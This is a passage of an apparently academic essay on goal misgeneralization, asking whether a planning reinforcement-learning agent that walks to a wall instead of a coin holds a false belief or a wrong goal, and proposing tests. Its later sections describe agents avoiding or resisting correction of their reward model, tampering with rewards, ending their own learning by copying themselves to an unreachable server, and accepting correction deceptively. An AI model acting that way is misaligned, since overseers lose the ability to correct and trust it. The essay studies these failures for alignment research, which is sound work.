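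A defender of the belief reading could ask what the demon is aiming at. De Font Reaulx raises a similar problem, in a set of slides, for views that start from goals. Acquiring a new terminal goal, one that the agent pursues for its own sake, looks like a learning process. Learning needs something to optimize, and a terminal goal was supposed to provide that. In the corridor, learning optimized the fit between r̂ and R, so it might seem that the agent's real goal is to get reward and that touching the wall is a mistaken guess about how to get it.

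Byrnes's model provides an answer, because the objective that learning optimizes belongs to the demon, and DEDRA needn't share it. Similarly, gradient descent reduces a squared error, but no one supposes the trained network wants small squared errors. Freezing the corridor agent removes the demon and leaves DEDRA with whatever desires she had at the time.

The model doesn't prove that r̂ is a desire, though, because Byrnes uses the word very broadly, for everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are possible and under consideration. Read literally, this would count the transition model as a desire too, since changing what the agent expects to happen can also change what it does. Byrnes later narrows the definition to a function that takes a plan or thought and returns how desirable it is. That describes r̂ and the value function better, but we still need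 an argument for treating them differently from the rest of the agent.

### Where the agent ends

If the whole system maximizes reward and the planning part doesn't, the question "does the agent have the wrong goal?" has no answer until someone says which of them is the agent. For the corridor, there are three places to draw the line:

| What counts as the agent | What it pursues | What the weights 2 and 8 are |
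|---|---|---|
| the planner alone | the highest total from whatever predictor it has | bad information from outside |
| the planner with its frozen models | contact with walls, and less strongly with coins | a wrong goal |
| the planner, its models and the training process | R | an error that more training could correct |

The goal reading depends on the middle row, while the belief reading is compatible with either of the others. The belief reading's claim that the goal is in the planner's code fits the top row, where r̂ only gives the planner information. Its claim that new rewards correct r̂ fits the bottom row.

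Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a way to draw the line by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would choose a different policy once its actions had different effects. One of their examples is a one-step actor-critic system, in which the critic gives a number for each possible action and the actor chooses an action. The actor's utility is

Y = Q(A),

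the number that the critic has given for the chosen action A. The critic's utility is

W = −(R − Y)²,

which is highest when that number matches the reward. Now change how actions affect the state of the world, while holding everything else fixed. The critic's best policy changes, because the rewards it has to predict are different. The actor's doesn't, because its utility depends only on the critic's numbers. The actor responds to the change only once the critic has. Kenton and colleagues therefore model the system as two agents with different utilities, neither of which is R.

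The planner relates to its reward model r̂ much as an actor relates to its critic. When r̂ is fixed, no change in the true reward R affects what the planner does. During training, r̂ adapts to R, as the critic does. On this analysis, the planner's objective is predicted reward, which supports the central claim of the goal reading.

Kenton and colleagues also modeled the same system more simply, as a single agent that pursues R. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) worked out when such a simplification is legitimate. The simple model must give the same results as the detailed one under every intervention the two share. They proved that the single-agent model passes this test for the one-step system, so a system can maximize reward even though neither of its parts does. In their model, however, the critic always makes the best response to its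 circumstances, so its predictions change to match when the reward changes.

A frozen r̂ can't adjust when rewards change. If walls start to carry a penalty of 100 points, the simple picture predicts that the agent will avoid them, but the frozen agent walks straight to one. The proof therefore supports describing an agent as a reward maximizer while it is learning, at least when it learns quickly and well, but not once it is frozen.

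Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy generally won't count as an agent after training, because it no longer adapts. They compare it to a thermostat, which would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. They also count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent. Applied strictly, this definition implies that the frozen corridor agent isn't an agent and has neither a right goal nor a wrong one. That seems too strict for the present purpose, since the corridor agent does compare outcomes and would take a different route if its planner detected that one was blocked.

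An agent can sometimes adapt even when its weights are frozen. In the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes two networks choosing between a left and a right arm, where only the left one gives reward. One network takes no input and learns "left". If someone swaps the rewards after training, it keeps choosing left. The other is a recurrent network, which has a memory, and it receives a record of its past rewards. If its training included such swaps, it might choose the wrong arm about five times and then switch, although its weights never change. Training has produced a second learning process inside the network, and that process pursues reward.

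Gwern concludes that the boundary we draw around each level is only a convenient and leaky abstraction. PlaNet receives images and past actions but no rewards when it acts, so it can't detect that the wall gives no reward unless the image shows this. The middle row of the table is therefore a fair description of a frozen PlaNet agent, though it may not be for an agent that receives its rewards and updates its estimates during an episode.

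### The dispute over AlphaZero

Gwern and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner have argued at length about whether systems like AlphaZero optimize reward. AlphaZero has the rules of its game and searches through possible continuations. If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. If the search stops earlier, a learned value function estimates the result.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning agents do not, in general, optimize reward. In his view, reward shapes an agent during training, and what the agent then pursues is a separate question. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free methods such as PPO, which produced the CoinRun agent. But in the exchange with Gwern, he held that its conclusion also applies to AlphaZero. He argued that most of AlphaZero's skill in choosing moves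 comes from the learned estimates, and that these might track something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces.

Gwern regards the network as a store of results that saves search time. If the search runs long enough, more branches reach the end of the game and their true results replace the network's estimates. Such programs sacrifice pieces when that makes a win more certain, because only the win counts. Gwern adds that the estimates come from reward and that further training corrects them. Turner accepts that an agent optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from searching directly on reward.

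Much of the disagreement between Gwern and Turner comes from their talking about different things. Gwern's point about longer searches is about a hard-coded reward that the search can reach. Turner's is about the learned value function, which estimates the reward beyond the point where the search stops. Gwern's claim that errors eventually get corrected is about the outer training loop.

The corridor shows how much depends on the hard-coded reward. Suppose that one version of the failing agent, like AlphaZero, receives the true reward for any plan whose end its search can reach, and uses the learned weights of 2 and 8 for plans that run further. Another version, like PlaNet, uses the learned weights for everything. The table gives the scores for going left to the coin and right to the wall:

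| Steps the search looks ahead | True reward where the search can reach | Learned reward throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | left 1.71, right 5.88 | left 1.71, right 5.88 |
| 3 to 5 | left 8.57, right 5.88 | left 1.71, right 5.88 |
| 6 or more | left 8.57, right 0 | left 1.71, right 5.88 |

With the true reward, the agent turns left as soon as its search reaches the coin, three steps away. With a learned reward predictor, no amount of search helps, because r̂ scores every imagined path. More search only makes the agent better at finding paths that r̂ scores highly. Gwern's argument from longer searches therefore holds for AlphaZero in principle, but not for PlaNet, Dreamer or MuZero, which can't search using the true reward.

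The argument from the training loop doesn't apply to the frozen agent, and it is only partly convincing for learning agents. r̂ converges on R only where the agent keeps collecting experience. In a large and changing world, where some actions can't be undone, the agent will never visit every state, and the two readings differ in the states it hasn't visited.

In his answer to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd draws on his research into dopamine and decision-making. He expects capable model-based agents to optimize reward, and thinks people do so too, but badly. Most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them a simulated life of maximally rewarding experiences, and he suggests that the thought of abandoning their families produces a negative prediction strong enough to outweigh the rest. The agents he has in mind choose by estimated future reward and are smart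 enough to estimate it fairly accurately. The failing corridor agent also chooses by estimated future reward, but its estimates are wrong. When r̂ is accurate, "it pursues reward" and "it pursues what r̂ rates highly" predict the same behaviour, so the behaviour of an agent with accurate estimates can't show which description is correct.

The goal reading fits agents that plan with r̂ directly, such as PlaNet, better than agents that act through a learned policy, such as Dreamer. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* explains that learned policies and value functions compress a great deal of information about one reward function, so they can't adapt at once when it changes. In a trained Dreamer agent, r̂ is therefore at most the goal its policy was trained to pursue.

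### Why the transition model isn't a goal too

The transition model also affects every plan. With a different transition model, the corridor agent may walk the other way, just as it does with a different r̂. If r̂ is a goal because it determines what the agent does, the transition model should be a goal too, which is absurd.

The natural reply is that the two parts do different jobs. We can write the score of a plan as

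score(plan) = G(T(plan)),

where T is the transition model, which turns a plan into a predicted course of events, and G adds up the discounted r̂ along the way. T says what will happen, and only G ranks what happens as better or worse.

The difference shows when each agent scores finished walks instead of plans. Suppose one walk ended at the coin after three steps and another ended at the wall after six. The agent with weights of 2 and 8 scores them at 1.71 and 5.88, so it ranks the wall higher. The earlier agent, with weights of 10 and 0 and a transition model that always predicted a coin at the end wall, also walks to the wall. But it scores the finished walks at 8.57 and 0, so it ranks the coin higher. Its transition model made it wrong about which plan leads to the coin but didn't affect which outcome it prefers. This matches the ordinary view that people who want different things can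 agree on all the facts about what will happen.

The reply assumes we can tell where T ends and G begins. If we swapped the internal codes for "touching the coin" and "touching the wall" everywhere in the transition model's output, and swapped the reward predictor's weights to match, every plan would keep its score and the agent would behave the same. But the larger weight would now belong to the code that used to stand for the coin. Whether this agent prefers coins or walls depends on what the codes mean after the swap. In PlaNet, we can find out by looking at the image that goes with a code. MuZero's codes aren't tied to images in this way, so its division between what will happen and what is preferable is less definite, and so is the claim that its reward predictor alone contains the goal.

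### Real coins and painted discs

Even in PlaNet, an error in r̂ need not be an error about what to want, because r̂ can depend on matters of fact. Suppose that R gives 10 for real coins and nothing for yellow discs that look like them. The agent sees a yellow disc. Its internal state leaves open whether the disc is a coin, and the reward predictor in effect assigns a probability of 0.9 that it is. So r̂ is 9, and the agent walks to the disc and collects nothing. Although the wrong number came from r̂, most people would say that the agent mistook the disc for a coin.

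A variation on Byrnes's model allows for this. In it, the demon edits a set of "assessment functions" instead of editing desires directly. Each function predicts something about a plan, and a simple formula turns the predictions into a degree of desirability. Byrnes thinks the brain works like this. One assessment might be how likely a plan is to lead to eating a lot of food. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger among other things, adds points to such plans when the person is hungry and takes points away when the person is too full. The model can therefore distinguish a mistake about food, which is an error in the assessment, from a mistake about what to want, which is an error in the formula.

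For the disc, the formula would be

r̂ = 10 · (probability that this is a real coin),

which is correct. Only the probability is wrong, so the error is a false belief inside the reward predictor.

But a defender of the belief reading can treat the original corridor in the same way. The formula could be 10 times the probability that a contact earns the reward, with that probability assessed as 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the wall. This again gives 2 for the coin and 8 for the wall. The formula then represents a desire for reward, which is not a mistake, and the error is entirely in the assessed probabilities. If any r̂ can be divided this way, the observation that only r̂ ranks outcomes no longer favours the goal reading.

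One answer is that the division has to exist in the agent as well as in our description of it. Several parts of an agent can use an estimate of whether something is a real coin. The transition model may use it to predict that the object will vanish when touched, and the decoder may use it to draw the next image. An estimate that serves all these purposes looks like a belief. The corridor agent doesn't compute a probability that walls earn reward, and if it did, only the ranking of plans would use it. This criterion is sensible but not decisive, because someone can have a belief that matters to only one decision, such as a belief about the price of a ticket for a journey they will make once. It may also be hard to tell which estimates are shared in a network that learned all its parts together.

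The other answer is to ask what would happen if the agent knew more about the outcome. If the disc turned over and showed a blank side, r̂ would fall from 9 to about 0, and the agent would lose interest in it. The corridor agent already accurately predicts that it will touch a wall and no coin, yet r̂ is still 8. The only fact it lacks is that touching the wall earns no reward. A defender of the belief reading would say the agent is wrong about exactly that fact. But a frozen agent of this kind has no input that could give it this fact, so no description of the outcome that it can take in would change its preference for the wall.

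## Tests that separate a false belief from a wrong goal

The two readings of the corridor agent agree about every step it takes. On the belief reading, the agent wants reward and thinks that the wall pays 8. On the goal reading, it wants to touch the wall, and 8 is how strongly it wants this. One formula for the score of a plan covers both descriptions:

score = Σ_t γ^t · (how much the agent wants a unit of x) · (how much of x it expects at step t).

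On the belief reading, x is reward, and touching the wall contributes 1 · 8. On the goal reading, x is contact with the wall, and touching it contributes 8 · 1. Only the product affects the plan, so we can't tell from one walk to the wall which description is right. More walks don't help, even if someone lengthens the passage or adds a second coin. Both descriptions predict the same new route as long as the agent learns nothing new about what gives reward.

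### What behaviour alone leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. A machine that learns what people want by watching them has to split a person's policy (a complete rule for what the person does in each situation) into a reward function and a decision procedure that turns the reward function into actions. The decision procedure includes every way the person falls short of rational choice, and they list false beliefs among these. Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some decision procedure produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the procedure that produces this policy whatever the reward function is.

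For the corridor, the possible explanations include these:

| What the agent wants | How it decides |
|---|---|
| contact with walls | takes the best route |
| reward | takes the best route, but wrongly believes that walls pay |
| to avoid walls | always takes the worst route |
| nothing | steps right regardless |

All four agents walk to the wall. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the sensible ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. If a sensible explanation fits, so does one in which the person wants the exact opposite and always chooses the worst option. The two are about equally simple, because two minus signs convert one into the other. An explanation like the one in the bottom row is among the simplest. A sensible explanation of a person needs a longer program because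 it has to specify how strong each bias is.

An experimenter who studies PlaNet can rule out the bottom two rows, because the code shows that its search picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. The experimenter can't use this fact to distinguish between the top two rows, because r̂ has the same role in both.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. The tests below rest on one such assumption, that a belief about reward should respond to evidence about reward, whereas a goal needn't. Someone who rejects this assumption can redescribe any result. For example, if an agent leaves a wall that gave no reward and goes to the coin, they can say it wanted walls until one gave no reward and coins from then on. No observation refutes this description, though it sounds contrived.

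People seem to make assumptions of this kind easily. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), volunteers watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one sequence, it spelled "paer" and later rearranged the blocks into "pear". The volunteers chose "pear" as soon as all four letters were stacked, and they stayed confident after the agent corrected itself. In another task, an agent used up a key, which left the gem it wanted locked out of reach. Volunteers still named the right gem, while a standard model, which allows only for random slips in otherwise good choices, shifted towards a gem the agent could still get. An observer who doesn't allow for mistakes would likewise conclude that the corridor agent wants the wall.

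Alanqary and colleagues count "paer" as a mistaken goal, though it could equally be called a false belief about how to spell "pear". Either way, the later correction shows that the agent didn't want "paer" for its own sake. The researchers also designed their sequences to make some explanations more likely than others. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house probably made a slip, but turning back at the bus stop suggests a failure to plan. An experimenter can do the same for the corridor by giving the agent an opportunity that we would expect it to use under only one of the two readings.

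In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to observe agents in small grid worlds and predict what they would do. It learned to infer the agents' goals and, in other experiments, to recognize that an agent had a false belief about where an object was. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because training on many similar agents had given the network strong priors about new ones. Applying the method here would require a population of agents already sorted into those with false beliefs about reward and those with wrong goals, which is the distinction we are trying to make.

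### Showing the agent the reward

The most obvious test is to let the agent touch the wall, give it the reward of 0, and see where it goes next.

If a training process refits the reward predictor on this episode together with the old ones, the weights become 10 and 0, and the agent next goes left to the coin. Both the belief reading and the goal reading predict this behavior. On the belief reading, evidence has corrected the error. On the goal reading, in Byrnes's picture, the demon has edited DEDRA's desires, and she now wants coins. Refitting by an outside process therefore shows that the error can be repaired, but gives little evidence about whether it was a false belief or a wrong goal.

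The result is informative only if the agent revises its own estimate while its weights stay fixed, so it must receive the reward as an input when it acts. An agent that wants reward should then expect less from the wall after one or more touches that bring no reward, and try the coin, whereas an agent that wants to touch walls has got what it wanted and should touch the wall again. If the agent is still learning, the experimenter can record when its weights change and when its behaviour changes. If it turns to the coin before any weight update, it revised the estimate itself.

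PlaNet receives no rewards while it acts, so we can't use this version of the test on it. If a frozen PlaNet agent returns to the wall, it hasn't ignored any evidence.

Refitting can also look more successful than it was. The corridor's predictor has only two weights, but a larger network might have a third feature that responds only when the agent touches the coin and the wall together. If this feature has weight c, the old episodes require a + b + c = 10 and the new one requires b = 0, which leaves a undetermined. If gradient descent starts from weights of 2, 8 and 0, and all three features respond with equal strength, it ends at a = 6, b = 0 and c = 4. The agent now goes to the coin, as it should, but r̂ there is still too low by 4. Because the agent can behave correctly while its predictor is still wrong, the experimenter should measure r̂ at the coin as well as watch the next walk.

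An agent can also have good reason to go somewhere that gives no reward. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where apples gave a reward of 1, monsters took 1 away, and shields gave nothing but protected against monsters. One agent was trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Shields had been useful throughout its training without ever giving a reward, so the lack of reward was no reason to stop collecting them. A fair version of the test needs a wall that is no use for anything else.

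The difficulty about refitting is greater for agents that keep learning. In another grid world, Shah and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped, and it never stopped learning. The chance of a new tree appearing at each step rose with the number standing, from one in a million with none to about 17% with three. The agent got better at chopping, wiped out nearly all the trees, and spent a long period with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum chance to zero, it never recovered. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post on these experiments, treats a learning agent's current behavior as the test and all its earlier experience as the training. It adds that an agent might end its own learning, for example by copying itself to a server that no training process can reach. Continued learning therefore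 gives evidence only if the agent's mistake leaves it able to learn.

### The agent that followed the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes close to the informative version of this test. The agent moved through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It received a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. Unlike PlaNet, it also received its past reward as an observation.

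In training, the landscape sometimes contained a partner, a programmed bot that visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow this partner and remember the order afterwards. DeepMind (2022) attributes this to the agent's memory, the partner's disappearances, a training signal that drew the agent's attention to the partner, and automatically varied worlds. It also reports that the agent could recall a demonstration long after the partner had left.

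Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it and collected one penalty after another. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert to the first spheres, noticed the penalty, and begun to explore. The researchers ran each pairing of agent and bot 100 times, in worlds with five spheres. Following the anti-expert earned a substantially negative total, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent still found its way around the obstacles, so it hadn't simply broken down. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place.

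Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe this as a wrong goal. They write that the agent can observe that its reward is negative, yet it competently pursues the goal of following its partner. The goal reading predicts this result, and it is stronger evidence than anything a frozen PlaNet agent could provide, because this agent did receive the information that its reward was negative.

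But the agent may not have been able to use the penalties it received. Its training partner always knew the right order, so nothing in training taught it that a penalty is a reason to distrust its partner. An agent that wanted reward and held a fixed belief that partners know the right order would have taken the same path. The experiment shows that the agent failed to learn from evidence, but whether it also shows a wrong goal depends on why the agent failed to learn. Two further measurements would help to find out.

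One test is to remove the partner and watch how the agent responds to a penalty. If it abandons a wrong order when alone but not when following someone, it can use the evidence but gives priority to following, which would favour the goal reading. If it never changes course after a penalty, it probably hasn't learned what penalties mean, and its behaviour with the anti-expert is much weaker evidence of its goal.

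The other test is to train a small additional network to read the expected reward from the agent's internal state. If the agent expects a penalty just before it enters the purple sphere and enters anyway, a false belief can't explain its action. Shah and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a scheduling assistant knows that Alice now prefers video calls but keeps booking restaurants. If the internal state instead predicts a positive reward every time, a false belief could still explain the behavior. The additional network could also mislead, because it may find information in the agent's state that has no influence on its actions.

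The proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns to be selective about whom it follows. If this works, agents have to be taught to revise an estimate in light of reward, and an agent that fails the test may have had no practice at doing so. I think the test's main weakness is that failure is not much evidence about goals without a control, although success is good evidence of a false belief.

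### Seeing whether the agent investigates

Another test is whether the agent tries to find out what gives reward. This requires changing the corridor's rules so that an episode ends only when the agent receives a reward. An agent that touches the wall and gets no reward can then still walk back to the coin.

Take an agent that wants reward and gives probability p to "only the wall pays" and 1 − p to "only the coin pays", with a reward of 10 either way. The coin is three steps away, the wall is six, and the walk from one to the other takes nine. If the agent tries the coin first, it reaches the wall, if it still needs to, at step 12. If it tries the wall first, it reaches the coin at step 15. The two orders are worth

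coin first: 10 · [(1 − p) · 0.95³ + p · 0.95¹²]

wall first: 10 · [p · 0.95⁶ + (1 − p) · 0.95¹⁵].

At p = 0.5, these come to 6.99 and 5.99, so the agent tries the coin first. The two orders tie at p ≈ 0.67. Above that, the agent goes to the wall first, finds no reward there, and returns to the coin. The failing corridor agent acts as if p were 0.8. An agent that really believed p was 0.8 would also start with the wall, but would then turn round and collect the coin at step 15.

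An agent with a fixed r̂ stays at the wall, because r̂ still predicts a reward of 8 for the next touch, while the coin offers 2 and is nine steps away. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall behaved similarly. Staying is also expected on the goal reading, since the agent's only goal is to touch a wall and it is already doing so.

But visiting both places doesn't prove that an agent is investigating. Suppose an agent has a fixed weight of 5 on each object, and predicts that each object gives reward once and that the episode then continues. It scores the two orders at 5 · (0.95³ + 0.95¹²) and 5 · (0.95⁶ + 0.95¹⁵), which are again 6.99 and 5.99. It plans to visit the coin and then the wall because it expects reward from both. The agent that wants to find out which object gives reward makes the same plan.

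A sign that correctly shows which object gives reward separates the two cases, if it stands just off the corridor and takes two extra steps to read. At p = 0.5, an agent that knew the answer from the start could expect 7.96. A two-step delay reduces this to 7.19, which is still more than the 6.99 expected without reading the sign, so the uncertain agent reads it. A three-step delay would be too long. The agent with fixed weights walks past the sign because it predicts no reward for reading signs and the detour would only delay its expected reward.

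An agent can also pass the sign because it is confident. At p = 0.95, even a one-step detour would lose more reward than the information could gain, although the agent would still turn back from a wall that gave no reward. At p = 1, it wouldn't do even that, because it considers no other hypothesis possible. This test therefore can't distinguish a false belief held with certainty from a wrong goal, which fits Cohen's view that the two descriptions then hardly differ.

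The opposite mistake is also possible. Designers often add random actions or a novelty bonus to make agents explore, so an agent may visit the sign or the coin even when it has no doubt about what earns reward. The experimenter can check by adding a second, equally new sign that gives irrelevant information, such as the colour of the next corridor. An agent that reads both signs equally often is probably attracted by novelty. The agent must also have learned in training that signs are reliable, or it has no reason to read either.

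Few agents can pass this test unless they are designed to track their uncertainty. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the training data, or a model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and asking a human when the candidates disagree. In the corridor, predictors with weights of (10, 0) and (0, 10) would disagree as soon as the coin and the wall were in different places. Shah and colleagues add that such a system may be too cautious if it requires all the candidates to agree, and may depend heavily on its initial assumptions if it averages them.

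### Offering a correction

The remaining test is to offer to replace the agent's weights with the correct ones, 10 and 0, and see whether the agent accepts. The offer could be a floor tile that triggers the update when the agent steps on it. For this calculation, the episode again ends when the agent first touches the coin or the wall.

| How the agent judges the offer | Without correction | With correction | Difference |
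|---|---|---|---|
| by its present r̂, with weights of 2 and 8 | 5.88 | 1.71 | −4.17 |
| by expected reward, 80% sure that the wall pays and trusting the correction | 5.88 | 7.60 | +1.71 |
| by expected reward, certain that the wall pays | 7.35 | 0 | −7.35 |

In the top row, the agent foresees that the update will send it to the coin, which its current weights value at only 1.71. It would accept a detour of up to 24 steps to avoid that loss of about 4.17. The agent in the middle row wants reward but is unsure what produces it. It would walk up to four extra steps to receive the correction, which it expects to reveal the truth, whatever that is. Measured by R, accepting the correction raises the result from 0 to 8.57.

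The bottom row shows the main way the test misleads. This agent wants reward, as it does under the belief reading, but it is certain that touching walls gives reward, so it regards the correction as a mistake that would reduce its reward by 7.35. It resists even more strongly than the agent with a wrong goal. The experimenter can tell the two apart by offering evidence instead of new weights, for example by letting the agent watch another agent touch the wall and get nothing. An agent that wants reward and can still change its mind should be interested in this evidence, while one that wants to touch walls has no use for it.

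*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* provides a theory of when agents welcome or avoid such changes. It describes "current-reward-function" agents, which imagine possible futures and score them all by the reward function they have when they choose. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same design as a way to stop agents from tampering with their rewards, since altering the reward function does not itself raise a future's score under the present one.

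Whether such an agent resists correction depends on whether its plans take the change into account. The running example is a grid world in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function wrongly pays for rocks, but if the agent passes the user, the user changes it to pay for diamonds, as intended. Four kinds of agent respond differently:

- A current-reward-function agent that foresees the effect of the change on its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks.
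- A current-reward-function agent that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor seeks the user out. It gets the correction on its way and gathers diamonds.
- An agent that is uncertain about the intended reward function, and knows that the user is trustworthy, goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.
- An ordinary agent that maximizes the reward it receives changes the reward function to pay for both, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

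The uncertain agent behaves as the belief reading predicts, and the agent that avoids the user behaves as the goal reading predicts. The last agent shows why the tile should give access only to r̂. If the tile also gave access to the training reward, an agent that wanted high numbers might use it to change what gets rewarded, and the experimenter would learn nothing about the agent's attitude to correction.

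PlaNet most resembles the agent that ignores the change, because it plans as if it will carry out whichever action sequence it picks. Its transition model predicts images and positions, but not changes to r̂. Everitt and Hutter distinguish between predicting what happens if the agent adopts a policy now, which something may later alter, and predicting what happens if it follows that policy forever. A planner that makes just the second prediction steps on the tile only if the tile is on its way. The test is then uninformative, and the agent's indifference doesn't show that it is willing to be corrected.

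*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* cites analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a method that estimates the value of the actions an agent will actually take, naturally take later changes into account. Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best possible actions, may naturally ignore them. Two agents with the same wrong r̂ could therefore respond differently to the tile because of how they learned to plan, even if no one intended the difference.

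The proofs also assume that nobody else can see the reward function and that changes to it carry no information about the world. If other agents can inspect it, an agent might accept a change in order to look cooperative. If the user's reaction reveals something useful, an agent might seek that reaction to learn from it. An advanced agent might also accept correction to avoid a penalty for refusing, like the deceptive system that Shah, Krakovna and colleagues imagine. A clean result therefore requires an agent that foresees its own updates and has no other reason to want or avoid them, but few existing planners even foresee their updates.

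### Verdicts for four agents

The hidden-coin agent is a good control because it has the correct weights and is wrong only about where the coin is. If the screen is removed, it should go to the coin at once, without any reward or any change to r̂. The frozen agent with weights of 2 and 8 can already see the coin, so removing the screen doesn't change its behavior.

For the learning agent in the table, a training process refits r̂ between episodes on the old and new data combined. The verdict on this agent depends on whether we count the training process as part of it.

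| Agent | After an unpaid touch of the wall | When it could investigate | When offered correction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen, weights of 2 and 8 | goes back to the wall | stays at the wall and ignores the sign | indifferent, or avoids it if it foresees the change | acts on a wrong goal, though a belief it can't revise would look the same |
| learning, refitted between episodes | goes back until the refit, then goes to the coin | ignores the sign | indifferent, or avoids it if it foresees the change | false belief if training is part of the agent, wrong goal if it isn't |
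| uncertain about reward, 80% sure of the wall | goes to the coin | reads the sign if the detour is short | seeks it out if it trusts the source | false belief about what pays |
| hidden coin, correct weights | looks elsewhere, if it registers that the coin isn't there | looks for the coin and ignores the sign about what pays | nothing to correct | false belief about where the coin is |

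## What each verdict implies for alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, draw practical conclusions from failures like the corridor agent's. Most of the conclusions that seem to require deciding between a false belief and a wrong goal depend instead on something an experimenter can measure without deciding.

### Whether greater capability helps

Ngo and colleagues use a planning agent to explain why it matters whether a failure is one of capability or of goals. A better transition model would usually make the agent less likely to act incompetently in new surroundings. But if its reward predictor is systematically biased, the same improvement may do harm, because the agent then plans more competently for the wrong outcomes.

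The corridor agent with weights of 2 and 8 shows how this can happen. Give it a poor transition model that, at each imagined step, has a 40% chance of losing the agent's position and predicting no contact with anything from then on. Each step now multiplies a predicted reward by 0.95 · 0.6 = 0.57, so distant rewards almost vanish from the plan. The table shows what happens as the model improves:

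| Chance of keeping the position at each step | Left, to the coin | Right, to the wall | The agent goes | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.27 | left | 8.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 3.13 | right | 0 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 5.88 | right | 0 |

With the worst model, the agent gets the coin only because the wall is too far away to score well. This changes once the chance reaches about 0.66, and from there on, the agent with the better model gets no reward.

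This calculation is the same whether the error is called a false belief or a misgeneralized goal. Someone who wrongly believes that a shop across town sells milk will also get there sooner with a better map. The outcome depends on which part of the agent is wrong. The earlier agent had correct weights but a transition model that always predicted a coin at the end wall, so a better transition model would help it immediately.

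The belief reading is more hopeful. People who learn more about the world usually lose some of their false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent might work out that walls give no reward. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares says he has often heard a version of this hope, that a smarter AI would surely know what we mean by "make people happy". He agrees that it probably would. A language model can already explain why keeping people permanently drugged shouldn't count. He thinks the hard part is making the AI's goal match what it understands. If designers reward an AI for making people happy and separately teach it what people mean by happiness, it could end up with two very different concepts of happiness.

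Soares also thinks people confuse two problems. An AI might pursue a concept of happiness that agrees with ours in ordinary cases and departs from it in extreme ones. Or it might never have pursued happiness at all, only a mixture of things that happened to balance in the right place during training. The weights of 2 and 8 look more like the mixture, because they add up to the right number only while the coin and the wall are together.

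Suppose the designers give the corridor agent a second network, which has learned the rules of the game from a written description and predicts every reward correctly, including 0 at the wall. If the planner doesn't use this network, the agent still walks to the wall. If the planner uses it in place of r̂, the agent turns left. So extra knowledge helps only if it can change the predicted reward that the planner uses. An experimenter can test this by measuring r̂ at the wall before and after giving the agent the information. The unused network also makes the belief reading harder to defend, because the agent may now count as knowing that walls give no reward.

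Ngo and colleagues see no reason to expect training to make this connection by itself. An algorithm such as gradient descent, rather than the network itself, selects the network's goals, favouring low training error and whatever the method is biased towards, such as simplicity. In the corridor, every pair of weights that adds up to 10 has zero training error, so there is no more reason to expect a more powerful network trained on the same episodes to end up at 10 and 0.

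### Whether knowledge generalizes further than goals

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, have claimed that once an AI's capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than its alignment. An AI could then keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing something its designers never wanted. There are several arguments for this:

- The world follows fairly simple laws, and general methods of reasoning may be simple too, whereas what people value seems to have no short description.
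- Reality reliably corrects false predictions, but doesn't correct a motivation that points at the wrong target.
- Good planning works for almost any target, so becoming a better planner does nothing to fix which target an agent has.

Demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, such as CoinRun, also count as weak evidence for the claim. On the goal reading, the corridor agent adds to this evidence, because its knowledge of how to move carried over to the test but its goal didn't. On the belief reading, the result isn't evidence about goals, because the agent's goal was still to get reward, and one piece of its knowledge held up while another failed.

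The inference therefore depends on the label, which is a good reason not to rely on it much. It is more useful to ask why the transition model generalized and r̂ didn't. In the corridor, this happened because the training data covered what the agent needed to know about moving but never included a coin without a wall. The same gap can make the transition model wrong instead, as it did in the agent that always predicted a coin at the end wall. We also can't assume that learned dynamics generalize well, because MuZero made errors on unusual action sequences, and some of them may have come from the transition part of its model.

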